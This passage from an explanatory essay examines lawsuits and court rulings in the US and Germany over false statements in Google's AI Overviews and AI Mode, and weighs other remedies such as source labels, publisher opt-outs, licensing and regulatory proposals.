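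Google argued that its overviews weren't statements of fact, because a disclaimer warned that AI may make mistakes and the overviews were only starting points for research. That argument is hard to reconcile with Google's public assurance that overviews appear when it has high confidence in them. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026, finding that the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

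The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over its AI tools, including its chatbots. He listed 22 false statements from August to October 2025, among them accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He says the tools also invented sources for their claims. Google doesn't contend that the statements were true. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in Delaware on 24 July 2026.

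Google sought dismissal by arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged that he had suffered damages, that anyone else had received the statements, or that Google had acted with actual malice. A public figure in the United States has to prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google did not argue for dismissal under Section 230, and it assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't have to decide either issue.

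The ruling is only a limited defeat for Google, because in Delaware a claim survives this stage if success is possible. Adams even accepted, for now, a Google tool's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe one output of a system he otherwise accused of making things up. Both sides can test the figure later, when they have to produce evidence.

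Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. But that court had evidence of the warnings the reader saw, and no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Starbuck alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 statements appeared. The letters could be evidence of actual malice if he can prove that they identified the same falsehoods and that the people responsible ignored them. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta but later dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

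### The German rulings

German courts have ordered Google to stop making particular statements. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Its leading source, a law firm's warning about another company, didn't mention the publisher.

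The publisher and one of its subsidiaries emailed a complaint to Google in February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They used the form, and about three weeks after the first complaint, Google asked for more information. On 28 May a regional court in Munich granted them an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026).

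Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine must act on ordinary search results only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. It reasoned that people can't make practical use of the web without search engines, and that a search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it can't readily investigate their claims. The Munich court found that these reasons didn't apply to AI Overviews, because links alone are enough to make the web usable and Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

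Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared an overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete claim by itself, even though readers could learn more from the article. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The browsing studies support the court on this point, since people rarely click the sources inside an overview.

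The court also worried that victims would have nobody to sue. The publishers couldn't have taken action against the linked websites, because those sites hadn't made the accusation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considered the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors" and planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

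Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims against a search engine over its AI summaries, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker. The court held that users understand the summaries as coming from other websites and that the operator only provides the technical framework. The two courts applied different laws, so both results could stand, but their descriptions of AI summaries are hard to reconcile. Grünecker finds the Berlin court's description more realistic and warns that Munich's approach could lead companies to suppress too much.

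On 24 September 2026, a court in Aachen extended the Munich court's reasoning to AI Mode. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor and former professor whose name brought up an account of a different former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and several employment disputes. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he found out, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter didn't help either. The court banned the statements less than four weeks after the first complaint. It found that Google could have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

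### Errors that nobody can sue over

In the Munich and Aachen cases, the engine mixed up two companies or two people. The sources didn't conflict, since each page could have been right about its own subject. None of these rulings concerns an engine that found an accusation on one page and a convincing denial on another, then repeated only the accusation.

The Munich reasoning would apply only partly to that case. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement mainly because no linked page made the claims, whereas here one page would have made the accusation. But the court also relied on Google having summarised and organised the material itself, and it noted that the text gave no hint of any other interpretation. An overview that attributed the accusation to a named website and included the denial would look less like Google's own statement. If other courts agree, reporting a disagreement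 between sources could reduce an engine's legal risk as well as help readers. A cautious company might instead show no overview for searches about people and scandals, leaving readers with the list of links.

Defamation liability is irrelevant to most conflicts between sources. A wrong opening date for the Bob Marley Museum damages nobody's reputation, and a tourist who repeats it has no claim against Google. Defamation law protects the people an answer is about, so a reader who took a dangerous dose of a drug because of an answer would need a different kind of claim.

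### What other people can change

Other measures can change which pages an engine is able to use, what it writes, or who gets visitors or money.

| Measure | Which sources the engine can use | What the answer states | Who gets visitors or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred Sources labels | No | No | Yes |
| Correcting a web page | No | Possibly | No |
| Publisher's opt-out | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
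| Licensing payments | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Newspaper investigation | No | Sometimes | No |
| Court order against a statement | No | Yes | No |

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets people choose websites they want to see more often. In May 2026 the company extended it to AI Overviews and AI Mode, where links to those sites now carry a label. Google's announcement, *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, describes no change to the answer itself. A reader who chose the Gleaner could see a labeled link to it beneath an answer that still gave 1987.

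People had chosen more than 345,000 different sources by then, and Google found that they were twice as likely to click a preferred one. That could lead to more checking, but people may choose sites they already agree with. Someone who believes a false claim about vaccines could use the labels to find a page that repeats it. This would be worse if Google used these preferences to decide which claim to accept, because two people could then get opposite answers, each with a preferred source listed beneath it.

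Google is also adding a "Highly Cited" badge to more of the articles on its results pages, and labeling articles that explicitly refer to a highly cited one. The badge shares a weakness with PageRank, since other articles can cite a report because it is wrong. The label on citing articles may be more useful for weighing sources, because it can show that two news stories depend on the same original report. It wouldn't show whether the museum pages share a source, because they repeat a phrase without citing one.

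Sometimes the most practical way to correct an answer is to correct its sources. The museum could put the right opening date on its website, and anyone with good evidence can edit a Wikipedia article. Neither requires Google's permission, though the engine still has to retrieve the corrected page and use it. Correcting sources doesn't help someone like the Aachen doctor, because Google's AI had attached accurate information to the wrong person.

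### Publishers that leave and publishers that get paid

Publishers can affect an answer by withdrawing their pages. Google already lets site owners control their inclusion in its AI features, and in January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to give publishers an effective choice. Agarwal and Sen welcome the greater control but doubt it will bring back lost visitors, because the AI overview still appears and answers the question from other pages. They are also unsure how opting out would affect a site's ranking in ordinary results over time.

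An opt-out can make a source conflict worse. If the Gleaner and the National Library of Jamaica withdrew their pages, Google would lose the best evidence for 1986, while travel sites that wanted visitors would probably stay. The retrieved pages might then no longer show the conflict, so even an engine designed to report disagreements would miss it. Agarwal and Sen raise the broader possibility that answers will deteriorate if many good publishers withhold their work.

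Licensing could persuade some publishers to stay. Agarwal and Sen point out that large publishers can negotiate payments more easily than small ones, which might concentrate money and visibility among already powerful companies. A local newspaper may be the only reliable source on a local event, but a licensing market would not necessarily pay it more for that.

### Newspapers and regulators

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health information. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists told the newspaper that this was the opposite of what patients need. Others listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that the right range depends on factors such as age and sex. After the report, Google removed the overviews for two searches about liver tests, but the newspaper found that slightly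 different wording still brought up similar summaries.

As with the advice-nurse numbers, an engine that presents one range as normal for everyone makes an error that may not be in its sources. Removing the overview sends readers back to the links, but this is safer only if they find a page that explains the differences.

Competition authorities have mostly pursued other concerns. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse while staying in Google Search. In the United States, the education company Chegg and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, brought antitrust suits over the effects of AI Overviews on their businesses. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reported that Judge Amit Mehta had ruled for Google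 in both, finding that the companies' claims rested on an "expectation" about Google's behaviour, not an agreement with it. Winning might have brought the companies money or visitors, but it wouldn't have settled how Google should choose between conflicting pages.

The British authority came closer to that question with another of its January proposals, which would require Google to show that it ranks results fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to investigate complaints from businesses. This could help a website that Google had unfairly excluded from its answers. But treating businesses fairly would not ensure accurate answers for readers, since Google could treat the museum, the hotel and the Gleaner equally and still give the wrong year.
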